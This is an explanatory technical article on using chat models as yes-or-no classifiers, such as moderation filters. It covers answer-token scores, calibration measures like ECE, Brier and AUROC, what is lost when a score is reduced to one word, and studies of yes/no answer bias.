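# Forcing yes-or-no answers from language models: lost confidence, unreadable answers and how to recover calibrated scores

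## How a chat model is used as a yes-or-no classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or harmful and harmless messages. Developers used to train a classifier for each task on many labelled examples. Many now skip this training and use a chat model, which is a large language model with extra training in following instructions and holding a conversation, such as ChatGPT or Claude. They send it the item with a question about it and tell it to answer with one word, yes or no. Ordinary code then treats the answer as the classification and acts on it.

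NVIDIA's software library NeMo Guardrails includes a filter of this kind for screening users' messages to a chatbot. The longer of the two sample prompts in NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* lists ten reasons to block a message, including abusive language, requests for the chatbot's own instructions, garbled text and any computer code. The message follows, then the question "Should the above user input be blocked?" and the cue "Answer [Yes/No]:".

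The model replies in text, so other code has to turn the reply into a decision. The library's parser, described in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers*, looks for keywords. A reply with "yes" or "unsafe" blocks the message, and one with "no" or "safe" lets it through. When the filter blocks a message, the chatbot apologises that it can't respond and the exchange ends. Whether "yes" signals danger depends on how the developer phrased the question. In the same library's fact-checking step, "yes" marks good content, so the code has to flip the parser's result.

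Other systems set up the yes-or-no question differently. Anthropic's moderation guide has Claude return a small structured record with a "violation" field that is either true or false. In *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025) asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical and told them to skip the reasoning and "just answer" yes or no. *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a family of moderation models that Google trained specifically to output a Yes or No token.

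### From prompt to decision

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Capitalization and spaces can change the token, so "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front can be three different tokens. A label token is a token that stands for one of the two answers, yes or no.

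Given the prompt, the network computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If token $k$ has logit $z_k$, then

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words whose logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The exponential of 1.2 is about 3.32 and the four exponentials add up to 7.49, so the first word gets a probability of 3.32 / 7.49 = 0.44. The others get 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

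The software then has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same probabilities always lead to the same word. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability, so the first word in the toy example would come up 44% of the time. The software can make sampling more or less random by dividing every logit by a setting called temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the first word's probability rises from 0.44 to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 it drops to 0.27, close to an even split among four words. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

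The model adds the chosen token to the text and runs again on the longer text to produce the next one. A bare verdict needs only one pass. ShieldGemma's prompt instructs the model to start its answer with Yes or No and then explain its reasoning. Because the model generates text from left to right, an explanation that comes after the verdict can't affect it. Reasoning models instead write out their reasoning first and give the verdict last.

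### The answer-token score

By the time the verdict appears, the model has already computed how probable each answer was. A developer with access to the probabilities can keep that information as the answer-token score:

$$S = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, read the two values at the first step of generation; for a model that reasons first, the place to read them is wherever the verdict falls. With a single token for each answer the formula gets simpler. Both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels, and dividing through by $e^{z_+}$ leaves a function of the difference between the two logits:

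$$S = \frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+} + e^{z_-}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_+ - z_-)}} = \sigma(z_+ - z_-)$$

Here $z_+$ is the logit of yes, $z_-$ is the logit of no, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* includes code for this calculation. The example checks the message "Create 20 paraphrases of I hate you" against a rule on harassment and prints a score of 0.731. That corresponds to a logit difference of 1, since 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 1 / 1.368 = 0.731.

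Greedy decoding reduces this number to a single bit. The model writes yes when $z_+$ is larger than $z_-$, that is, when S is above 0.5, so scores of 0.51, 0.731 and 0.999 all give a yes. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, state that this requires generation to be limited to the two labels. Otherwise, the most probable first token may be "I", the opening of "I can't help with that", and the reply is then neither word, whatever the value of S. With sampling at a temperature of 1 and the same restriction, the model writes yes with probability S, so about 27 runs in 100 on Google's harassment example would return no.

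In practice, each label usually corresponds to several tokens, such as "Yes" and "yes". *Granite Guardian* (2024), the paper on IBM's moderation models, adds up the probabilities of all the high-ranking tokens that contain "yes" and does the same for "no", ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces. This captures more of the model's probability, but the score can then disagree with the word the model outputs. If "Yes" has probability 0.30, "yes" 0.25 and "No" 0.45, the summed score for yes is 0.55, but greedy decoding picks "No" because it is the most probable single token.

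The ratio also doesn't show the total probability of the two answers. If P(yes) = 0.6 and P(no) = 0.2, the score is 0.75. It is also 0.75 if the probabilities are 0.006 and 0.002, although the model will then almost certainly write something else. To correct for this uncertainty, Zeng and colleagues' formula for ShieldGemma can add a constant α to both P(yes) and P(no) before taking the ratio. With α = 0.01, the first score is 0.74 and the second is 0.57. They set α to zero for their benchmark runs, which reduces the formula to S.

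### Measuring how good a score is

A number between 0 and 1 looks like a probability. Whether it deserves to be read as one is a separate matter, and softmax, as Giovannotti and Gammerman point out, guarantees nothing of the sort. A score is calibrated if it agrees with observed frequencies: among all the items with score $s$, a share $s$ really are positive. In symbols, with $Y = 1$ for a positive item and $Y = 0$ for a negative one,

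$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s] = s$$

So of 100 messages that score 0.75, about 75 should violate the policy.

In a made-up batch of ten messages, five score 0.9, and four of those are real violations. The other five score 0.2, and two of those are violations. The filter overestimates the chance of a violation in the first group, where the actual rate is 0.8, and underestimates it in the second, where the rate is 0.4.

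Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a figure on this. It sorts the $N$ items into $M$ bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the share of positives in each bin, $\bar{y}_m$, with the bin's average score, $\bar{s}_m$. Each gap counts in proportion to the number of items in its bin, $n_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_m - \bar{s}_m\right|$$

For the ten messages this is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.2| = 0.15, so the scores are off by 15 percentage points on average. The measure has known weaknesses. Its value depends on the number of bins, and errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel out. A useless classifier can also get a perfect score. Six of the ten messages are violations, so a filter that assigned 0.6 to every message would have an ECE of zero, even though it could not separate violations from other messages.

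The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way. It is the average squared distance between score and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (s_i - y_i)^2$$

The four violations scored 0.9 add 0.01 each to the total squared error, and the harmless message scored 0.9 adds 0.81. The two violations scored 0.2 add 0.64 each, and the three harmless messages scored 0.2 add 0.04 each. The total is 2.25, which divided by ten messages gives a Brier score of 0.225. The filter with a constant 0.6 does slightly worse, at 0.24. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected result only by reporting the true probability. Plaud and colleagues give the standard way of splitting such a score into two parts. For these ten messages, 0.025 comes from miscalibration and 0.200 from refinement, meaning how well the scores separate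 items with different chances of being positive. Assigning better scores to the same two groups could remove only the 0.025.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, leaves calibration out altogether and looks only at ranking. The curve plots the share of positives that the classifier catches against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, as the decision threshold slides from one end of the scale to the other. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive outscores a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half:

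$$\text{AUROC} = P(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S^+ = S^-)$$

Six violations and four harmless messages make 24 pairs. The violation scores higher in 12 of them, the two tie in 10, and the harmless message scores higher in 2. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If every 0.9 became 0.51 and every 0.2 became 0.01, AUROC would stay at 0.71, but the calibration error would change.

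A set of verdicts, by contrast, gives one point on that curve. At the threshold of 0.5, the example filter catches four of six violations and blocks one of four harmless messages, and these two rates determine its operating point.

### What chat training adds

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, has all of this machinery too, but it is poor at following instructions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, reproduce an early example in which the prompt was "Translate to French: The small dog" and the output was "The small dog crossed the road." The model continued the text instead of translating it. A base model given a moderation question might similarly continue with a second question.

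Developers fix this with two further rounds of training. Instruction tuning continues next-token training on instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment then uses pairs of possible replies, one marked as better, to train the model towards the better one. After that, the model usually answers yes or no when asked to.

The same training also teaches the model to write other things where the verdict should go. In one of the textbook's preference pairs, the question is whether garlic helps with colds. A yes or a no would answer it, but the preferred reply is "It can be helpful against colds, but may make you stink," which contains neither word. Developers also add refusals to the training data, pairing dangerous questions with responses that open with "I can't fulfill that request." A habit of refusing is awkward in a moderation filter, where the model is given harmful messages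 to classify.

### Why developers use the format, and what goes wrong

Developers use chat models this way mostly for practical reasons. They need no labelled training data and can change the policy by editing a paragraph of English. A one-word reply is fast and costs very little to generate, which matters when the filter checks every message. Anthropic's guide uses a small model for the same job to reduce the cost further. The program can use the answer directly in an if-statement. Verdicts are also easy to count, and anyone with a set of correct answers can calculate the accuracy or the share of violations caught.

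Three problems follow from the format. One is lost confidence, because the verdict is the same for a borderline case and an obvious one, which leaves the user no threshold to adjust. Yoon and colleagues describe two users with different needs. A researcher studying deaths outside hospital wants to find every possible case and will accept false alarms, while a team recruiting for a clinical trial wants only people who clearly meet the criteria. With a score, both could use the same classifier and set different thresholds. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) raises the same objection to searching the reply for a label, and names first-token probabilities as one alternative.

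The format can also change the answer. A model that must answer in its first word cannot work through a hard case beforehand, and it may favour one of the two words for reasons unrelated to the item.

An answer is unparsed when the code cannot extract a single yes or no from it. Someone has to decide in advance how to handle these answers. NVIDIA's filter, for example, treats an empty reply as unsafe, so if a reasoning model reaches its token limit (1,024 by default) before giving a verdict, the filter blocks the message even if it is harmless.

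## What is lost in theory when a score becomes one word

It takes no experiment to work out what lost confidence can cost. A made-up batch of 1,000 messages will do. Of these, 100 are harmful, and the filter's answer-token scores are perfectly calibrated and, to keep the sums short, take only four values:

| Score | Messages | Harmful | Harmless | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 6 | yes |
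| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 16 | yes |
| 0.14 | 100 | 14 | 86 | no |
| 0.01 | 800 | 8 | 792 | no |

Greedy decoding answers yes when the score is above 0.5, so the filter flags 100 messages, catching 78 harmful ones and missing 22. Someone who sees only the words can't tell flagged messages with a 90% chance of being harmful from those with a 60% chance, or unflagged messages with a 14% chance from those with a 1% chance. Of the 22 misses, 14 are among the 100 messages that scored 0.14. A moderator with the scores would look there first, while one without them would have to search all 900 unflagged messages.

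### Lost confidence and "calibration loss"

Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, call the miscalibration part of a Brier score "calibration loss", which is easy to confuse with the loss just described. Merging the 0.14 and 0.01 groups into a single "no" increases the other part, refinement loss. Calibration loss depends only on the number the user then assigns to that "no".

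The algebra behind the split is short. Take a group of $n$ messages that all received the same forecast $s$, and let $C$ be the share of them that are harmful. The average squared error in the group is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s - y_i)^2 = (s - C)^2 + C(1 - C)$$

The first part is the squared distance between the forecast and the actual rate. The second is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with that rate, and it stays the same whatever $s$ is. Averaging over all the groups gives

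$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(S - C)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[C(1 - C)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Both terms add to the classifier's loss, so a lower refinement term means better separation. Silva Filho and colleagues credit the split to Sanders, who published it for the Brier score in 1963. DeGroot and Fienberg later derived a similar split for every proper score with a yes-or-no outcome, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) treats the general case.

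In the example, the four scores match the actual rates, so their calibration error is zero and their Brier score of 0.0350 is all refinement. Computing a Brier score for the bare verdicts requires treating yes as a probability of 1 and no as 0. Each of the 44 wrong verdicts then has a squared error of 1 and each right one has an error of 0, for an average of 0.0440.

How much of that rise the user can get back depends on how far relabelling the outputs can lower the loss. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves that calibration error is the amount by which the best possible relabelling lowers the loss, and refinement error is the loss that remains. The best relabelling replaces each output with the actual rate of harmful messages behind it. Of the 100 messages marked yes, 78 are harmful, so yes becomes 0.78. Of the 900 marked no, 22 are harmful, so no becomes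 0.024. This lowers the Brier score to 0.0386. No rule that starts from the verdict can do better, because it has only two possible inputs and therefore at most two outputs, and these two values give the lowest score.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give a formula that chains such steps together, from a coarse signal to a finer one. Writing $V$ for the verdict as 0 or 1 and $C_V$ for the harmful rate behind it, and using the fact that $S$ is calibrated here,

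$$\mathbb{E}[(V - Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(V - C_V)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(C_V - S)^2] + \mathbb{E}[S(1 - S)]$$

Summed over the 1,000 messages, this is 44.00 = 5.38 + 3.66 + 34.96. The 5.38 comes from treating the words as certainties, and relabelling removes it. The 3.66 comes from merging the groups (2.16 in the yes pile and 1.50 in the no pile), and relabelling can't remove it. The remaining 34.96 was there before the scores were cut. Cutting them therefore added 9.04, and about 40% of that is permanent unless the user gets more information from the model.

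A filter that gave every message the base rate of 0.1 would have a Brier score of 0.09. Using the scores lowers that to 0.0350, and using the relabelled verdict lowers it to 0.0386. By this measure, a verdict with a known track record keeps 93% of the improvement that the scores provide.

The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, penalizes the bare words much more heavily. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a single wrong answer held with certainty makes it infinite, and the verdict is wrong in 44 cases. After relabelling, the average loss is 0.156, against 0.132 for the original scores, so nearly all of the added loss was calibration error.

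Relabelling a yes as a 78% chance of harm requires labelled messages, because the number can't be read from the word itself. It also depends on the mix of messages staying the same. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves a formula for adjusting a probability when the base rate changes but the distribution within each class does not. If harmful messages fell from 10% of traffic to 1%, a yes from this filter would mean a 24% chance of harm instead of 78%. The scores would need the same kind of correction.

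### One operating point

A developer who has the scores can set the cutoff between any two neighbouring groups. Flagging only the 0.9 group catches 54% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.7% of the harmless ones. Adding the 0.6 group raises those rates to 78% and 2.4%, and adding the 0.14 group raises them to 92% and 12%. The number of possible cutoffs can't exceed the number of distinct scores. *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs* (Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit in models that write out only a few round probabilities.

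With only yes-or-no verdicts, 78% of flagged messages and 2.4% of unflagged ones are harmful, and the user can't adjust that split. A user who wants fewer flags has to drop some at random. Keeping a random 60 of the 100 flagged messages would catch about 47 harmful ones, while the 60 with the highest scores contain 54. Choosing at random loses even more when the user wants to flag more messages. A random 100 unflagged messages would contain two or three harmful ones, compared with 14 in the group scored 0.14.

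One way to try to shift the balance between wrong yeses and wrong noes is to reword the prompt. Yoon and colleagues added a sentence telling the model that one of these errors was worse than the other. On the grammar task, a warning against wrongly accepting sentences should have made the small model Llama 3.2 3B say yes more cautiously. Instead, its precision, the share of its yes answers that were right, fell from 0.868 to 0.759. The opposite warning did raise the share of acceptable sentences it found, from 0.547 to 0.660. Even when a warning works, the caller doesn't control how far it shifts the balance. Where the service lets the caller bias the label tokens, the caller can set the cutoff at an exact score with the one-bit threshold queries of Plaud and colleagues.

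AUROC puts a figure on the ranking that the verdict gives up. The batch has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless message. Counting ties as half, the scores put the harmful message ahead in 84,560 of them, an AUROC of 0.940. For a verdict, the harmful message comes out ahead only if it got a yes and the harmless one got a no. If TPR is the true positive rate and TNR the true negative rate, the chance of that is TPR × TNR. The pair ties if both got the same word. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, shows that with half credit for ties the sum collapses:

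$$\text{TPR}\cdot\text{TNR} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{TPR}(1-\text{TNR}) + (1-\text{TPR})\,\text{TNR}\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{TPR} + \text{TNR})$$

Here that is (0.780 + 0.976) / 2 = 0.878.

This figure depends heavily on how ties are counted. The verdicts tie in 21,032 pairs, nearly a quarter of the total, and the scores tie in 8,248. Software that gave ties no credit would report 0.780 × 0.976 = 0.761 for the same verdicts. Muschelli found that this happens in practice. On one small dataset, the usual packages in R, Python and SAS reported 0.604, as did one command in the statistics program Stata, but another Stata command reported 0.364. It is therefore worth checking how the software treats ties before comparing a verdict's AUROC with a score's. Muschelli also warns that plotting software joins the verdict's single point to the corners of the graph with straight lines, as if the classifier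 could operate anywhere along them.

About 94% of the fall in AUROC from 0.940 to 0.878 comes from the "no" pile, where the verdict no longer ranks the 0.14 group above the 0.01 group. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains why AUROC is so sensitive there. For calibrated scores, it amounts to an average of decision losses in which the model's own scores serve as the thresholds. Since 800 of the 1,000 scores are 0.01, 80% of the weight falls on a threshold of 0.01, which suits a user for whom one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms. Few moderators would choose that threshold, so the fall should not be read as a measure of practical harm.

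*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) makes a more basic objection. A doctor deciding on a treatment needs the chance of illness given the prediction, but the two rates on the curve give the chance of a prediction given the true condition. For the filter, the useful figure would be the 78% of flagged messages that are harmful, which the curve doesn't show. The objection seems right for decisions, but AUROC is still a fair measure if the question is only how well a score ranks items.

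### Where the cut belongs

To find out what the missing threshold is worth, one has to put a price on errors. Suppose a message has probability $p$ of being harmful, a false alarm costs $c_{FA}$, a miss costs $c_M$ and correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the message has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FA}$, because it is a mistake only if the message is harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,c_M$. Flagging is cheaper when $(1-p)\,c_{FA} < p\,c_M$, that is, when $p$ exceeds

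$$t^* = \frac{c_{FA}}{c_{FA} + c_M}$$

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. The filter should then flag the 0.14 group as well, although 86 of those 100 messages are harmless. The table gives the total cost of each possible cut, in units of one false alarm:

| Flag scores of at least | False alarms | Misses | Cost if errors are equal | Cost if a miss counts nine times |
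|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 46 | 52 | 420 |
| 0.6 (the verdict) | 22 | 22 | 44 | 220 |
| 0.14 | 108 | 8 | 116 | 180 |
| 0.01 (everything) | 900 | 0 | 900 | 900 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the cost from 220 to 180. Relabelling the verdicts as 0.78 and 0.024 would not have helped, because those values lie on either side of 0.1 and the filter would still flag the same 100 messages.

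Elkan derives the threshold in a more general form, which also allows correct decisions to carry costs or benefits, and gives an example where no single threshold works. A bank is deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Compared with the right decision, a false alarm on a $100 payment costs $22 and a miss costs $120, so the bank should refuse once the chance of fraud passes 22 / 142, or 15%. For a $1,000 payment, the same calculation gives 4%. Because the threshold depends on the amount, a yes-or-no answer based on one fixed threshold can't give the bank the right decision for every payment.

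With equal costs, however, the formula gives a threshold of exactly 0.5, which greedy decoding already uses, and the verdict's total of 44 is the lowest in its column. A user with equal costs would make the same 1,000 decisions with all the scores, so the one-word answer loses nothing useful for that purpose. This holds only if the scores are calibrated and the software takes the most probable word. If it sampled at a temperature of 1, the filter would sometimes write no for a message at 0.9, and the expected number of errors would rise from 44 to about 70.

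The two kinds of error don't have to be equally bad, either. No message in the batch scores between 0.14 and 0.6, so every threshold in that range leads to the same decisions. The verdict is therefore the best choice for anyone who thinks a miss is between two-thirds as bad and about six times as bad as a false alarm. A real filter with scores spread over the whole range would have a narrower range of thresholds that lead to the same decisions, but errors near the threshold would also do less harm, because either decision about those messages has nearly the same expected harm.

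The Brier score fits into the same picture. Plaud and colleagues write it as an integral over thresholds, which for a batch like this one comes to

$$\text{Brier} = 2\int_0^1 \left[\,t\,\text{FA}(t) + (1-t)\,\text{Miss}(t)\,\right] dt$$

where FA(t) and Miss(t) are the shares of all messages that become false alarms and misses at threshold $t$. The bracket is the average cost per message for a user whose costs imply that threshold, scaled so that the two error costs add up to 1. For the bare verdict it is 0.022 at every threshold, and twice that is the 0.0440 from before. For the scores it is also 0.022 between 0.14 and 0.6, and lower everywhere else. The entire gap between 0.0350 and 0.0440 thus comes from users whose costs put them outside that range.

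Relabelling changes the bracket only at thresholds below 0.024 and above 0.78, where the right policy is to flag everything or nothing. The 0.0054 it recovers therefore comes entirely from knowing when to ignore the model's answer. That can be useful, but it doesn't make the filter any better at telling messages apart.

Many published evaluations could not have detected any of this. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them. Accuracy weights false positives and false negatives equally. In the example, accuracy is 95.6% whether the user applies a 0.5 cutoff to the scores or has only the words.

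### What the arithmetic assumes

All of these figures are based on the first table, in which the scores are calibrated and sort the messages well. Measurement is needed to tell whether a real model's answer-token scores do either, and the results can be mixed even within a single study.

In *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) put yes-or-no questions about medical images to several models, including MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3. When they asked it whether a chest X-ray was free of findings, it answered no for every image, so its true positive rate was zero. Its answer-token scores still distinguished normal X-rays from the others, with an AUROC of 0.921, but the one-word answers lost that information. With a threshold of 0.005, which the researchers had chosen on separate images,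 the model recognised 94.5% of the normal X-rays and correctly rejected 69.6% of the others.

A best threshold below 0.5 is not necessarily a sign that a model leans towards no. Wienholt and colleagues interpreted it that way when it occurred for 11 of 13 findings, but their best threshold was the one with the highest sum of true positive and true negative rates. For calibrated scores, that rule places the cut at the base rate, so a rare finding gets a low threshold even if the model has no bias. In the batch of 1,000 messages, the rule treats one miss as being as bad as nine false alarms and puts the cut at 0.14.

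On G1020, a set of eye images, the same model's scores had an AUROC of 0.494, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.437 to 0.551. This is no better than guessing, and no choice of threshold can improve on it.

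## Experiments on whether the yes-or-no format changes the answer

MedGemma answered "no" for every chest X-ray because of something other than the images. The cause could be the word "no" itself, the wording of the question or the demand for a binary choice, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. Controlled experiments can help us find out because they keep the item fixed and change only how the model has to answer.

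### Yes or no against a rating

In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, judge 210 value statements on topics such as abortion and the date of Thanksgiving. Each prompt described a survey respondent and told the model to answer as that person would. In one version the model rated its support from 0 to 10, and in the other it answered yes for support or no for opposition. The researchers counted ratings above 5 as support. The models supported the statements in 74.5% of cases when they gave ratings, but in only 60.7% when they answered yes or no.

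The word "no" can't explain all of this. Support was 65.7% when the models had to write 1 for support and 0 for opposition, and 58.7% when the digits were swapped. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to these answers and estimated the shift at about −1.0 in log-odds (95% interval −1.7 to −0.4). A statement that a model had rated at the midpoint would therefore get support only about 27% of the time in the binary format.

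A second experiment used 213 news headlines. On a scale from 1 to 6, the models rated 39.9% of them as positive. When the models had to answer K or L, with the meanings of the letters balanced across trials, they judged only 24.6% positive. The share was similar, 23.2%, when they were asked whether the headline was positive. When they were asked whether it was negative, they often answered no as well, which raised the share of positive judgments to 59.3%. The average of the two wordings is 41%, close to the figure from the ratings. A tendency to answer no doesn't explain the K and L result, which was about as low even though the word "no" didn't appear.

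These gaps depend on which ratings count as a yes. Someone might reasonably rate a proposal 6 out of 10 and still refuse to endorse it outright, and be honest both times. The value statements have no correct answers, so the first experiment can't show whether 74.5% or 60.7% is the better figure. For the headlines, Lu and colleagues had human judgments. Compared with those judgments, the models' ratings showed no consistent bias, while their binary answers leaned negative. However, the human judgments were also ratings on a scale, which may favour the rating format.

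Ratings also change with the scale. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reports that changing only the numerical range of a scale moved 18.2% of texts into another category. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), models gave consistent scores across scales on fairly objective tasks such as detecting toxic text, but much less consistent scores when they graded the quality of open-ended writing. A gap between a verdict and a rating therefore doesn't prove that the verdict is wrong.

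### Acquiescence and the word "no"

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which is called acquiescence. If models had learned this tendency from human text, the yes-or-no format should produce too many yeses. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this on nine classification tasks with legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. The neutral version offered two named options, such as whether a clause was valid or void. The other versions turned the first option into a yes-or-no question: "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that it is valid?", "Don't you agree that it is valid?" or "Do you disagree that it is valid?"

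In English, all five models chose the first option less often when it became a yes-or-no question. GPT-4o picked it 2,129 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version and said yes 1,249 times in the yes-or-no version, a fall of 26 percentage points. The other models' rates fell by between 15 and 41 points. The shifts in German and Polish were also large, but in no consistent direction. In German, GPT-4o's acceptances more than doubled, from 132 to 283.

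Braun concluded that models in English favour the word "no" regardless of what it means. The counts for the "disagree" wording don't support that. A "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" accepts the clause, so a consistent model should say no as often as it chose "valid" in the neutral version. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times but said no to the disagree question only 1,390 times. Braun reports this as a 190% rise in noes because the comparison is with the 479 times the model chose the second option. The table gives the English counts, with a last column worked out from them:

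| Model | First option, neutral question | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Share of yes in the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,915 | 2,279 | 2,004 | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2,704 | 1,416 | 2,660 | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,985 | 2,557 | 1,789 | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,768 | 1,289 | 3,125 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,417 | 1,918 | 49% |

A model that answered consistently would answer yes to exactly one question in each pair, or 50% of the time. Four of the five models answered yes more often than that. Compared with the neutral question, rejection of the first option rose in every English version, whether the model had to write "no" or "yes" to reject it. Part of this rise may come from the neutral question, which always listed that option first and could have inflated how often models chose it. The study clearly shows that the format changes answers, but not that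 a preference for one word is the reason.

Whether the shift hurts accuracy depends on the errors a model made before. With the plain yes-or-no wording, GPT-4o's correct rejections rose by 48% and its wrong rejections by 29%. Gemma's correct rejections roughly doubled, but its wrong rejections more than quadrupled.

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, examined which questions produce the extra noes. They first tested what each of four models knew, allowing "I don't know" or "unanswerable" as a reply, and sorted factual questions by the results. They then asked the questions in two formats, one requiring a yes or no and the other offering a choice between two fuller answers that meant the same as yes and no. The models gave more negative answers in the yes-or-no format, and the difference was largest when they lacked the relevant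 knowledge. A "no" in such cases can mean little more than "I can't confirm this", but the questions have known answers, so the extra noes include real errors. Supplying a relevant passage or allowing "I don't know" generally reduced the effect, while asking the model to reason step by step tended to increase it.

### Telling the word, its position and the verdict apart

When a model answers "no", it rejects a proposition, writes a particular word, and usually picks the option that the prompt printed second. Any of the three could bias the model toward "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them with 1.35 million calls to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. The models judged 20 moral dilemmas, such as whether to harm one person to save several. The main analysis uses 18 of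 them, because two about veterinary cases triggered refusals at some providers.

Each dilemma comes with a pair of opposite questions, one asking whether the model approves of a course of action and the other whether it opposes it. Let $p_+$ be the share of answers that endorse the action when "yes" endorses it, and $p_-$ the share when "no" does. The bias is

$$d = p_+ - p_-$$

A model with a settled view endorses the action equally often whether "yes" or "no" is the endorsing answer, so $d$ is zero. A model that always says "no" never endorses the action when "yes" is the endorsing answer and always does when "no" is, so $d$ is −1. Huang ran every pair twice, once with "yes" first in the instruction and once with "no" first. Swapping the order reverses a bias towards a position but doesn't change a bias towards a word, so half the sum of the two values of $d$ measures the word bias and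 half their difference measures the position bias.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, −0.91 when "yes" was printed first. Of this, −0.70 came from favouring the word "no" and −0.21 from favouring whichever option came second. Reversing the order would leave a bias of −0.49. Some of this model's replies could not be decoded, so its figures are based on fewer complete sets of questions than planned.

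This still doesn't separate the word from the verdict, since "yes" always affirms the proposition in the question. In a further set of prompts, Huang replaced the words with the letters A and B and varied which letter stood for the affirmative answer, which one came first, and whether the question asked about approval or opposition. Any preference that remains after averaging over all of these must be for affirming or denying itself. Sonnet 4.5 had almost none (+0.04). GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had +0.42 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58), and the preference persisted with other pairs of labels. The same model had scored only −0.08 on the ordinary yes-or-no pairs, so a standard check with reversed questions would not have revealed this preference. In that format, a preference for affirming may have cancelled out a preference for the word "no". Several other recent models, including Claude Sonnet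 5, showed a smaller version of the same pattern.

Reasoning did not reliably remove the bias. It reduced Sonnet 4.5's overall bias by 0.70. In Sonnet 4.6, it nearly eliminated the bias towards a position but left the bias towards the word. In GPT-5.6-Luna, the preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22, although the overall bias hardly changed.

The bias appeared mostly in dilemmas where the model rated the two courses of action similarly. In clear-cut cases, both questions of a pair led to the same judgment, so a test made up of such cases can make a biased model look unbiased.

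Huang's calculation assumes that approving and opposing are exact opposites. But someone who is undecided can answer no to both questions without contradiction, so part of a lean to "no" could be a neutral view that the format gives no other way to express. A neutral view doesn't depend on which word the prompt lists first, so it can't explain the effect of that order.

Huang also let the models state a decision in their own words and had other models classify the text. Two families of classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies and never assigned opposite decisions. The classified decisions correlated at about 0.87 with the ratings. This agreement between methods suggests that they measure the same underlying judgment, but it can't show that the judgment is right, because moral dilemmas have no answer key.

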